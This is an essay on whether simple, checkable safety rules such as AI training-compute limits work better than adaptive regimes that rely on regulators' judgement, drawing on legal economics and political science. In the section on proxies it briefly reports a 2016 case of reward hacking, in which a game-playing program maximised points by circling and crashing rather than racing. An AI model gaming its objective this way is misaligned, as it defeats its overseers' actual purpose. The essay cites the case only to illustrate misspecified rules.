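# Why simple, checkable rules often win over adaptive safety regimes in policy

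## Two ways to regulate a danger, and three ways to win

Governments use safety regulation to try to keep dangerous activities, such as flying aircraft, selling medicines or burning coal, from harming people. A government can write a short rule that anyone can check, like a speed limit. It can also set up a regime in which officials judge each case, keep backup safeguards in place and change their demands as knowledge grows. A common view is that the short rule tends to win. Governments now face this choice with artificial intelligence (AI), where the danger is new and changes fast.

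Two invented AI laws can serve as examples. The first, the training limit, forbids training a model with more than a stated number of operations without a licence. The second, the risk duty, requires the developer to satisfy a regulator that risk is acceptably low, and to do so again as evidence changes. Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs while fitting a model to its training data, and engineers count them as floating-point operations, or FLOP.

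### What the terms mean

The training limit is a rule, which in legal theory means a command whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts. The risk duty is a standard, a command whose content a judge or regulator settles afterwards, like "take reasonable care". A developer cannot know exactly what "acceptably low" requires until a regulator has examined its model. (Engineers and environmental agencies often use "standard" for a numerical limit, which in the legal sense is a rule.) *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinction for AI. It contrasts "principle-based" regulation, such as a demand that the most advanced AI systems be safe and secure, with "rule-based" regulation, such as a demand that developers test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

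A simple rule depends on one or very few facts, however long the law around it is. The training limit could be part of a two-hundred-page statute with chapters on licences, penalties and appeals, and it would still be simple as long as one number determines who needs a licence.

The great attraction of a compute limit is its checkability, meaning how easily and reliably an outsider can establish whether someone kept the rule. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An inspector can multiply those three figures, get about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and compare the result with the limit. A second inspector will get the same answer, whereas two inspectors who apply the risk duty to the same model may read the same test results and disagree.

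Legibility is a related idea that applies to the thing governed rather than the command. It means how easily an outside authority can see, count and compare what it governs. James C. Scott, who popularized the term in *Seeing Like a State*, gives an example in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. People in Durham, Connecticut, call a small road the Guilford Road because it leads to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher has to ask which of several Durham Roads the caller means, so the state calls it Route 77. Chips in a data centre are legible in the way Route 77 is. An engineer's sense that a model behaves oddly under certain prompts is closer to the local name, because it is useful on the spot but hard for an official to record or compare.

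The training limit uses a proxy for danger, chosen because officials can count it. When the proxy is the amount of computation used to train a model, the trigger is called a compute threshold, and real AI laws contain several. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to provide ways to change the number and, if need be, replace the metric.

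Scott also describes a proxy that backfired. In the late 1790s, France under the Directory began to tax dwellings by their windows and doors, which let an assessor estimate a house's size by counting its openings from outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and the state kept the tax until 1917. Scott says that the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century, though he gives no figures. The tax was never a safety measure, but safety rules can be gamed in the same way, because people who know which quantity the law counts can change that quantity and leave everything else as it was.

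How well a proxy works depends on its congruence, which is how closely the cases it covers match the harm lawmakers want to prevent. The training limit would cover a huge model that only forecasts the weather but miss a small one trained on pathogen design.

After such a miss, the outcome depends on resilience, a system's capacity to absorb surprises and failures and keep protecting people. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky described resilience as "learning from error how to bounce back in better shape". He argued that it usually serves people better than trying to prevent harm in advance, but allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. That exception matters because people can learn only from errors they survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to shocks, and describes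 current efforts to build it against AI harms as uneven and largely untested.

The training limit alone provides no second line of defence. The risk duty could provide one if the regulator used it to require monitoring after release, incident reports and a way to withdraw a model. This would be adaptive oversight, in which regulators revise requirements as evidence arrives and rely on review, judgement and overlapping safeguards. The developer's main document is often a safety case, which gives the regulator a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

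### Simple is one thing and fixed is another

The training limit and the risk duty differ in two ways that are easily confused. One is whether few facts or many decide the outcome. The other is whether lawmakers fix the content in advance or leave it for someone to judge later. All four combinations exist, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis that much later work takes as its starting point, insisted on keeping the two differences apart. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, again treats how detailed a command is and when someone supplies the detail as separate characteristics.

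| | Few facts decide | Many facts decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in advance** | A speed limit; the training limit | A tax code |
| **Judged afterwards** | "Drive reasonably" | The risk duty, where a regulator weighs a full safety case |

Fixed law can be complex. A tax code, for example, may distinguish hundreds of kinds of income, yet a patient taxpayer can work out the tax due before earning any of it. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, weighs the extra burden of learning and applying such detail against the finer control it gives over behaviour.

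"Drive reasonably" is a simple standard, the combination people tend to forget. It stays simple only while courts apply it fairly coarsely; weighing thirty circumstances of each journey would make it a complex standard. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, in *On the Virtues of Simple Standards*, argue that a coarse standard can still produce finely adjusted behaviour. In their account, drivers are unsure what a court will demand, and their guesses tend to vary with what the law ideally would demand, so a driver on an icy road expects the court to require more care and slows down. Beliefs about a fixed rule follow its actual text more closely, so lawmakers who want drivers to slow down on ice have to write ice into the rule. If this is right, a short, vague standard can provide some of the flexibility that people credit to elaborate regimes.

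Simplicity does not guarantee certainty. In *Complexity and Simplicity in Law*, Driesen (2014) argues that the relation between a law's complexity and uncertainty is so ambiguous that the two need separate names. He also argues that complexity has no fixed relation to costs or benefits.

These distinctions matter when interpreting the evidence. If a short, fixed rule does better than a long regime that relies on judgement, we can't tell from that comparison alone whether the rule succeeded because it was short or because it was fixed. A legislature that wrongly credited the shortness might replace a good detailed rule with a bad short one.

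How often the authorities revise a command is a separate question. In the United States, the legal limit on particles in outdoor air is a fixed number at any given time, but Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind it every five years. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how the limit changed as studies accumulated. The limit first covered all suspended particles, then only those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, because the smaller particles turned out to be most strongly associated with illness. The agency often missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, this adaptive process produces a fixed, checkable rule, and any comparison of simple rules with adaptive regimes has to allow for such hybrids.

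### Adoption, enforcement, protection

A law can win in three ways. It wins at adoption when a government enacts it, at enforcement when the people it binds comply, and at protection when it reduces harm.

A rule can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another, as the two invented rules show. Suppose that a legislature passes the training limit because every member can explain it to voters, but gives nobody the power to inspect data centres. If a developer then reports only half the operations it used, no one finds out, so the limit has been adopted but isn't enforced. Now suppose that inspectors do their work and every developer complies, but engineers learn to reach the same dangerous capability with a tenth of the computation. The limit is then perfectly enforced, but the public is no safer. The risk duty might instead stall in the legislature because nobody can say what it would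 require of whom, even though a competent regulator with that power would have caught the small dangerous model.

International lawyers have long used a similar division. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) distinguishes implementation (passing the laws and building the institutions that put a commitment into practice), compliance (conduct that matches the rule) and effectiveness (how far the rule produces the desired change in behaviour). Protection is a slightly stricter standard than his effectiveness, since a rule can change behaviour as its drafters wanted and still fail to reduce the harm.

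Raustiala mainly warns that high compliance may be a sign of low effectiveness. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so official figures showed nearly perfect compliance even though the quotas restrained almost nobody. Later evidence suggested that even those figures overstated compliance, because the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its data. In the 1990s, the former Soviet states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and their factories polluted less. Developers would likewise comply perfectly with a training limit set above anything they planned to build. Conversely, they might often exceed a strict limit by a little and still train far smaller models than they would have without it.

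AI poses a version of the problem that whaling did not, because the regulated object can change after the inspection. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines fairness audits of language models that organisations rent from outside providers. A developer can meet a fixed audit metric while the bias moves somewhere the metric does not cover. Audit evidence also applies to only one version of a model, so when the provider changes the model, the legal duty continues but the evidence of compliance lapses. This second problem affects the risk duty at least as much as the training limit. The requirement that one "must do so again as evidence changes" addresses it on paper, but makes the review endless.

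### The claim, strong and weak

The claim tested here has a strong form, that simple rules usually win, and a weak form, that they win under identifiable conditions. Each form contains three claims, one for each sense of winning, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

The strong form has a problem even at the adoption stage, because legislatures are clearly willing to pass complicated laws. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measured all federal statutes in the United States and Germany year by year. In both countries, the text in force in 2018 was more than one and a half times as long as in 1994. It also contained more cross-references, so readers more often have to combine passages from several places to understand one provision. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) extends the count to regulations from 1998 to 2019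 and finds growth there too, of roughly 30 to 40 per cent for German regulations. Neither study settles the matter, because length doesn't measure how many facts a rule depends on, and a code can grow by adding thousands of simple rules. *Complex Societies* also traces most of the growth to welfare and tax law, which differ from the control of dangerous technology.

The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Who Likes Simple Rules?* is a more direct challenge. It collects cases in which people reject a clear rule in favour of someone's discretion. Drivers prefer police officers to speed cameras, and three in four expect officers' discretion to work in their favour. University departments tell new professors to publish enough papers in good journals but refuse to say how many are enough. Hanson's best guess is that most people think they are the sort of person informal judgement favours. A reply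 titled *Response To* adds that a simple rule takes power from whoever would otherwise decide, so the powerful have a reason to resist it. Hanson picked his examples to show a pattern, and many concern the allocation of jobs, college places and money, where more people can hope for special treatment than when the danger is a reactor or a pathogen.

Other evidence points the opposite way. McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes of "planned adaptation", which they define as a prior commitment to re-examine a policy from scratch and an organised effort to gather new facts for doing so. They screened 32 federal initiatives meant to revisit existing rules, and only five qualified. Six of the others were promises of regular review that the researchers could not confirm anyone had kept. The search was informal and the 32 are not a sample of all regulation, so the result does not show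 how often adaptive regimes survive. It does suggest that governments promise revision more readily than they carry it out. Yet three of the five cover air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety, where many lives are at stake.

The weak form is more plausible, but anyone who holds it has to name the conditions before looking at the result, or else any outcome will fit. Schuett and colleagues come close to doing this for AI. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles under close supervision and move towards specific rules over time. They list the assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that developers are better placed than officials to invent safety practices. They say that heavier reliance on rules might be preferable where those assumptions fail. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and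 information. This is a reason not to let regulators write detailed rules, but it also seems to be a reason to doubt that they can judge a safety case, so Schuett and colleagues call for an urgent build-up of regulatory capacity.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic and political theory can explain why a simple rule would win if people faced certain costs and incentives, but not how often they face them. Experiments and surveys can isolate what makes a policy attractive, though the respondents are seldom legislators and their answers have no consequences. Statistical tests on banks provide evidence about protection because they compare how well simple and complex measures predicted failure, but a measure may predict less well once banks have a reason to manipulate it. Before-and-after studies examine real changes in the law, but other things were changing in the same years.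 Case histories can follow one law from enactment to its effects decades later, but people tend to write up the striking cases. Field studies show in detail what officials fail to see, though each usually covers only a few places. The record of AI rules is the most direct evidence about AI. By December 2026 it is long enough to show what legislatures will adopt, but it doesn't yet show much about whether the rules prevent harm.

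## Economic theory: what precision costs and what it buys

Economists who study law weigh the costs and benefits of how a legal requirement is worded. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) does this for a real safety rule, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 1959 ban on piloting a commercial airliner after turning 60.

### Three ways to ground a pilot

Diver imagines a lawmaker who wants a pilot to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents that pilot might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. No inspector could apply that standard directly, so the lawmaker needs other wording, and Diver judges the candidates by three qualities. Wording is transparent if everyone concerned gives it the same definite meaning, accessible if people can apply it to an actual case without much trouble, and congruent if it produces the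 outcomes the lawmaker wanted. A rule's checkability depends mostly on transparency and accessibility, and the protection it gives depends mostly on congruence, although a rule must be usable to protect anyone.

| Wording | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60. | Everyone reads it the same way and can apply it in seconds. | It grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones flying. |
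| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. | It is short and sounds close to the purpose. | Two examiners can disagree about the same pilot, and each may need a long inquiry to decide. |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other readings match a disqualifying entry in a set of tables. | It is objective and may separate high risks from low ones accurately. | Pilots and officials need a full set of readings and the patience to work through the tables. |

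An exception for fit 60-year-olds raises the same difficulty, because the lawmaker has to say who counts as fit. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying, and a full medical profile requires the tables again.

A rule is also hard to judge just by reading it. If everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the vague wording would be as transparent as the age limit. Diver suggests that a researcher could ask a sample of the people bound by a rule to decide invented cases. Their agreement with one another would measure transparency, their agreement with the lawmaker's own answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He admits that such tests would be expensive and rough. A rule can do perfectly on one of these measures and terribly on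 another. For example, a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be transparent, but it would not serve the lawmaker's aim of safety.

The later history of the age limit shows how a crude proxy can survive criticism. The FAA conceded at the start that no data picked out a specific age. The pilots' union sued and lost, and when individual pilots asked for exemptions, the agency refused them all without a hearing. Congress then ordered a medical study. The study panel reported in 1981 that no convincing medical evidence supported 60, or any other particular age, but still recommended keeping the rule, because no available test predicted a pilot's loss of function well enough to replace it. Pointing out that a proxy is crude doesn't help much unless someone has a better predictor, and sometimes nobody does. (The same issue comes up with measures that predict bank failures.)

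Diver also narrowly favored the age-60 rule. By 1983 a replacement pilot cost about $250,000 to train and 500 to 1,000 pilots were reaching 60 each year, so the rule wasted far more skill than it had in 1959. But individual hearings for so many people would also have been expensive, and some pilots would have passed despite failings no test could detect. He could not confidently weigh the lost skill against these problems, so he let the modest saving from avoiding hearings decide. In 2007 Congress raised the age to 65 but kept a fixed limit.

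Diver also used this reasoning to predict how different authorities will word their rules. An agency with a crowded docket should prefer transparent rules because it has to apply them so often. Of four agencies whose penalties he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the most transparent penalty rules. Legislatures should tend toward vaguer wording, because agreeing on a number gets harder as a body has more members and their values differ more. They may settle for "unreasonable risk" and leave somebody else to define it. If Diver is right, simple rules are at a disadvantage at adoption, the stage where people commonly expect them to do best.

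### Paying once or paying every time

Diver sorted the costs of a legal command into four kinds: those that depend on how many people comply, and those of covering the wrong cases, writing the command, and applying it. In 1992, Kaplow used similar costs to compare rules with standards in four steps.

A rule costs more to write than a standard. Before an agency can list the substances banned from the water supply, it has to study which ones are hazardous and at what concentration. A standard that forbids the release of "hazardous substances" lets the agency postpone that work.

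The standard then costs more each time a business has to decide what to do, because the business must investigate its own chemicals and guess how a court will rule. It also costs more each time a case reaches a court or regulator, which has to settle a question the list would have answered. Finally, people are more likely to follow the law when they can learn cheaply what it requires, so they usually comply more closely with a rule than with a standard.

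The whole comparison fits on one line. A rule is better when

**W < n × (A + H)**

Here W is the extra cost of writing the rule, and n is the number of times someone has to work out what the law requires. A is the extra cost of interpreting and applying the standard each time. H is the extra harm each time under the standard, and is negative if the standard prevents more harm than the rule does.

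Suppose, with invented figures, that a list of banned disposal methods costs $1.8 million more to write than a general duty of care. On each occasion, a business spends $50 reading the list or $1,000 on advice about the duty, so the list saves $950. One occasion in a hundred leads to a hearing, which costs $5,000 under the list and $25,000 under the duty. The less expensive hearings save another $200 per occasion on average, so A, the total saving per occasion, is $1,150. For now, let H be zero.

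| | A common solvent, 20,000 occasions | A rare chemical, 30 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of writing the rule (W) | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Extra cost of using the standard (n × A) | $23,000,000 | $34,500 |
| Cheaper form | Rule | Standard |

The rule becomes worthwhile at about 1,565 occasions. Kaplow gives dry cleaning and automotive fluids as examples of frequent decisions, where without a rule thousands of small firms would each have to find out the same facts. The relevant number is how often people face the decision, which may be very different from how often they go to court, because a clear rule can guide many people who never see a judge.

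Frequency favours a rule only if the rule is reasonably congruent. Suppose the list fits the danger so badly that it lets through, on average, $1,100 more harm per occasion than the duty would. H is then −$1,100, and A + H is only $50. The rule would need 36,000 occasions to pay for itself, so the standard is better even for the common solvent. If the misfit costs more than $1,150 per occasion, the rule is worse than the standard however often it is used, and each further occasion adds to the loss.

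### Why a standard may be the cruder of the two

Kaplow separates the question of how simple a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A judge applying a standard would need almost unlimited time to consider every circumstance, and nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes. Standards therefore take less into account than people often assume. Kaplow points out that many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked, without further guidance, what safety measures were appropriate. Even when a court does make fine distinctions, they improve conduct only if people can predict them beforehand.

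He also questions the usual complaint that complicated rules burden everyone. Most drivers never carry hazardous substances, so they can ignore complex rules about which roads lorries may use to carry them. The few who carry them regularly will learn the details, and the benefit of controlling their routes can easily outweigh the effort of learning the rules. Similarly, a detailed AI rule that binds a handful of large developers need not burden anybody else. The best argument for a short AI rule is therefore that officials can check it more reliably or that legislators can agree on it more easily, not that developers would find a long one too hard to learn.

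Rules can also change, as the American particle limit did. Kaplow sees no reason to think that heavily rule-governed fields such as tax change more slowly than the law of negligence. He is sceptical of leaving a standard vague so that courts can learn from experience. A court learns from the cases that reach it, perhaps one every few years, whereas an agency could commission a study straight away. This is a good reply to people who equate standards with learning, but it is weaker where nobody yet knows what to study, as with dangerous abilities that developers discover only after training a model.

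### Large firms and weak regulators

Kaplow's basic comparison assumes that everyone can know the cost of complying. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (2014), Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser drop that assumption. Their main example is bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. More capital makes the whole financial system safer, but only the bank itself knows what holding more would cost it. A regulator using a rule has to base the requirement on its best guess about that cost. A regulator using a standard announces that banks must take due care, watches how much capital they choose to hold, and infers something about their costs before settling the requirement.

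To illustrate the value of this information, suppose that high capital at one bank is worth $10 million to the public. It costs the bank $4 million if the bank is a low-cost type and $14 million if it is a high-cost type. The regulator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the bank is low-cost. A rule requiring high capital produces a net gain of $6 million with probability 0.7 and a net loss of $4 million with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of $3 million. If the regulator could learn the bank's type and require high capital only from a low-cost bank, the expected gain would be $4.2 million. A standard could therefore add at most $1.2 million.

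But the bank can anticipate the regulator's response. Suppose that raising capital late, after a year of holding too little, costs an extra $8 million. A low-cost bank can hold too little on purpose, because by the time the regulator acts, raising capital will cost $12 million and be worth only $10 million. A regulator that cares about total welfare will not require it. The standard then gains nothing, while the rule would have gained $3 million. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a regulator facing one large bank and high adjustment costs may do better by committing to a rule before the bank acts.

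Holding back works only for a firm large enough to influence the final requirement. If there are hundreds of small banks, none of them can do this, so the regulator can learn more about compliance costs from their choices. Standards also become more attractive as the regulator's uncertainty grows, because there is more to learn.

Kotowski and colleagues describe rules as "immune to strategic posturing", but this immunity has limits. The regulator in their model starts with beliefs formed from experience, consultants' studies and hearings, and a large firm can try to influence all three before the regulator writes the rule. They also assume that the regulator enforces announced rules even against a bank for which compliance turns out to be wasteful, whereas real regulators sometimes give in.

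*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert 2021, revised November 2025) shows that a vague standard can increase compliance when the state lacks the means to enforce its laws, because people find it harder to tell that enforcement is weak. This differs from the usual view that standards cost more to enforce and so lead to less compliance. A driver who passes a police car at 20 miles an hour over the limit and never receives a fine learns that the police are not enforcing the limit, and will probably speed again. If the law says only "drive reasonably", the missing fine could also mean that the police thought the driving was reasonable, so the driver learns less and may go on being careful. Complicated laws can have the same effect as vague ones.

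This result reverses one of the main arguments for checkable rules, because a rule that makes violations easy to see also shows when the regulator fails to act on them. But the effect depends on people not knowing how strong the regulator is, so it seems likely to fade when a few well-advised firms deal with the same officials year after year.

### When the proxy stops tracking the danger

A rule can be over-inclusive, catching harmless cases, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a sign forbidding vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive because it excludes electric cars, but if it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive because it admits anyone carrying a speaker. A rule can also make both errors at once, as the pilots' age limit did.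 Lawmakers often accept some of each error to get a rule that people can follow.

These errors can grow after the law passes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "misspecification" to describe a legal rule's reliance on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game, but rewarded it for points because that was easier. The program learned to circle one spot and repeatedly collect the same bonuses, crashing into other boats as it did so. Points had been a fair sign of good racing until training began to maximise them.

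Technical progress can ruin a proxy even when nobody is trying to get round the law. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers became faster, the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, to 85,000. But by the late 1990s buyers could link unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could keep that power from them. The government could change the limit fairly easily, but it did not replace the measure until 2006, years after it had stopped working.

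Firms can also deliberately break the link between a regulated number and the danger it stands for, as French peasants did when they built houses with fewer windows to avoid tax. Before the law sets a limit, a number may track a danger well because people who build dangerous things need a lot of whatever it measures. Once a limit gives firms a reason to lower the number without reducing the danger, officials can no longer rely on old data about how well the number predicts danger. Researchers have measured this kind of adjustment around several legal thresholds.

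In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, modified two of them to fall outside the rule's definition and sold the new versions in China. A year later Commerce banned those too, waiving its usual 30-day waiting period. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The first redesign would have defeated this simple rule if officials had not watched how firms responded and been able to act fast.

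*The Governance Misspecification Problem* is better evidence of how proxies fail than of how often, because it collects failures and does not count the rules that worked. Several of its cases also have little to do with simplicity. A highly detailed 1992 law on home music recording did not cover the first MP3 players because a key definition excluded computer hard drives. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer "without authorization", a phrase so vague that prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service until courts narrowed it. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature replaced its definition with a more detailed one.

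The article recommends avoiding proxies where possible, stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing rules regularly and making them quicker to update. It acknowledges that American agencies often treat existing review requirements as a formality. This is consistent with what McCray and colleagues found when they looked for programmes that had carried out the reviews they promised.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

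Together, these models favour a rule when many people face the same decision, when officials already know roughly what to require, when a few large firms could manipulate a standard, and when mistakes are expensive to correct later. They favour a standard when the decision is rare or varies a lot, when officials have much to learn from what firms do, when no firm is large enough to influence the result, and when the available proxies go out of date quickly.

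Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meets some conditions from each list. Only a few companies train such models, and each releases a small number a year, so Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. Diver defended vague criteria in a similar case. The US official who chartered national banks in the 1970s received about 120 formal applications a year and decided them centrally, and a new bank's prospects depended on too many things for a formula to capture. Licensing also suits vague criteria because the regulator decides before the applicant acts, so the applicant doesn't have to guess at a later judgement.

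The small number of companies favours a standard in Kaplow's analysis but a rule in that of Kotowski and colleagues. A developer that has already paid for an enormous training run can argue that starting again would waste the money. Because that argument may be correct, the developer has a reason to put itself in that position. It has less leverage when the remedy costs little, such as a delayed release or an extra filter.

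The cost of drafting hardly matters here, because a few million dollars spent on writing a law is little next to the billions in damage that one mistake could cause. Kaplow's comparison therefore depends almost entirely on H, the difference in harm. If H is large, a rule or a standard can be worth having even if it applies only once. The sign of H depends on whether a regulator's judgment of a model's danger is more accurate than a fixed number, which the theory can't settle. The pilots' panel could at least compare age with a range of medical tests. Regulators of AI have a shorter record to work from, and their main proxy for danger, the computing used in training, is becoming less useful. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. As costs fall, a fixed computing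 limit catches more models that have become ordinary and misses more that have become powerful.

The most useful approach is probably to settle some legal questions with a numerical threshold and others with judgement. Thousands of organisations train models and need to know whether the law covers them. That question comes up often and should be cheap to answer, so a threshold suits it. The few organisations above the threshold then face decisions that are rare, varied and important, and judgement suits those better. Even for these organisations, a lawmaker who takes Kotowski and colleagues seriously would fix in advance the duties that are most expensive to add late, such as securing a model's files against theft before training starts. This division works only as long as the threshold continues to cover the dangerous models, because a regulator will never examine a model that falls below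 it.

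## Political theory: why legislators choose rules they can state and count

Economists ask which wording of a law would serve the public best. The legislators who choose the wording also have to win elections, keep a majority together and hand the law to an agency they may not trust. Political scientists use these pressures to explain the form laws take. Several of the pressures favour a short rule, but some of those same pressures can also produce a vague law or a very long one.

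### Credit and blame

In *Congress*, a 1974 study of how the wish for re-election shapes what American legislators do, Mayhew defined credit claiming as acting so that people believe a legislator personally made the government do something good. He thought credit went mostly to benefits small enough for one member to have arranged, such as a dam in the home district. Hardly anyone would believe a member who claimed responsibility for a bill to curb inflation, because hundreds of others also voted on it and voters can't easily find out who did the work. A visible safety rule may bring a member little credit for the same reason.

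On large questions, members do better with what Mayhew called position taking, which means publicly stating a judgement, for instance by voting. One House member told an interviewer that talking back home about having sponsored an act wasn't getting through, so the member began to stress support for the act instead. A position has to be easy to state, but "I voted to make it safe" is as easy to state as "I voted to ban it". Mayhew's theory can explain why legislators want a law they can describe in a sentence, but not why that law should contain a number anyone can check.

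The reward may also be smaller than legislators hope. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a study of the US Congress, finds that survey respondents believe credit claims and respond well to them, but that few of the claims reach the public.

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. A fixed formula can help politicians avoid blame. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, reported that programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget adjusted automatically for inflation. Legislators had given up regular chances to vote for popular increases, which makes more sense if they also wanted to avoid repeated fights that would disappoint somebody than if they mainly wanted credit.

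Fear of blame could also work against adaptive oversight. After an accident, a legislator who voted for a ban can point to that vote, while one who voted to let a regulator weigh the evidence has to defend whatever the regulator decided. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. They say adaptive laws require legislators to fund evaluators, revisit old choices and explain revisions that might look like backtracking, but they think elections reward visible action. Their paper is an opinion piece in favour of leaving most AI harms to the courts, and it doesn't test the claim.

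Some evidence contradicts Weaver's premise. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, notes recent findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, although political scientists had thought such cuts typically lose votes. Voters may be more forgiving than Weaver assumed, or politicians may be good at hiding the cuts. Politicians may also act on an exaggerated fear of punishment. Another difficulty is that Weaver's list of ways to avoid blame includes "passing the buck", which favours a vague law that leaves the hard decisions to somebody else.

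### Tying an agency's hands

A legislature that passes a safety law usually relies on an agency to carry it out, and the agency may have different goals. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast extended their 1987 argument about why legislators cannot simply wait for the agency to depart from their goals and then correct it.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the strictness of a pollution law runs from 0 to 10, and current law is at 0. The House wants 4, the Senate wants 6 and the President wants 8. Each prefers whatever is closest to its own position, and each can block a new law. They agree on 6, but the agency then carries out the law at a different level of strictness.

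| What the agency does | Who prefers this to the original deal | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces at 5 | The House | The House blocks any return to 6. |
| Enforces at 7 | The President | The President vetoes any return to 6. |
| Enforces at 9 | The President | All three can agree on a correction, but only to somewhere between 7 and 8. |

In the last case, the policy is one step from the President's ideal of 8, so the President will reject anything below 7. The original deal therefore cannot be restored, even though nobody's preferences have changed and everyone can see what the agency did.

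Since punishing an agency afterwards works so badly, McCubbins and colleagues expect legislators to restrict it beforehand. If the coalition can state its deal as a definite outcome, legislators do best to write that outcome into the law. If the right policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing, they can't do this, so they control the agency through its procedures. They can decide whom the agency must hear, how much evidence it needs and who has to prove what. For example, a company had to prove a drug safe before selling it, whereas the government had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. Procedures also slow the agency down, giving affected groups time to warn their allies in the legislature.

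Legislators who distrust an agency therefore write a specific rule only when they know what they want it to require. For a new technology, this theory seems to predict that they will choose something like the risk duty, with hearings and burdens of proof attached, over the training limit.

The history of American air pollution law fits this account. In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fairly loose procedures for making rules. Courts then required the agency to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress had not expected this and could not undo it, because too many people who could block a change preferred the new policy. Congress responded in 1977 by tightening the procedures, requiring the agency to keep a fuller written record and explain its decisions more clearly. This is only one case, though,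 and McCubbins and colleagues chose it to illustrate their theory.

### Lines that everyone can see

A coalition also has to agree on where to draw the line. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, which help explain why some lines are easier to agree on than others. A focal point is a solution people settle on because each expects the others to expect it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock, even if it is no closer than any other spot.

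If some legislators want a training limit of 8 × 10²⁴ operations and others want 1.3 × 10²⁵, they may well settle on 10²⁵. That limit is no better justified than 1.1 × 10²⁵, but anyone who proposes 1.1 × 10²⁵ has to defend it and invites a colleague to propose 1.2 × 10²⁵. Zero stands out even more, which may be part of the appeal of an outright ban. Diver expected large legislatures to have trouble agreeing on numbers, but round numbers and zero may be partial exceptions because they are focal points.

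Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of such a line. Schelling's Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. By 2005 no government had used a nuclear weapon in war for sixty years. Schelling gave much of the credit to a taboo that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had noticed, and deplored, as early as 1953 (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Heroes of Arms Control*). He thought that "a large part of [nuclear weapons'] uniqueness derives from their being perceived as unique". A small nuclear bomb can do less damage than a large conventional raid, but everyone can tell whether a country has used any nuclear weapons at all. If the rule allowed small ones, governments would argue about what counts as small.

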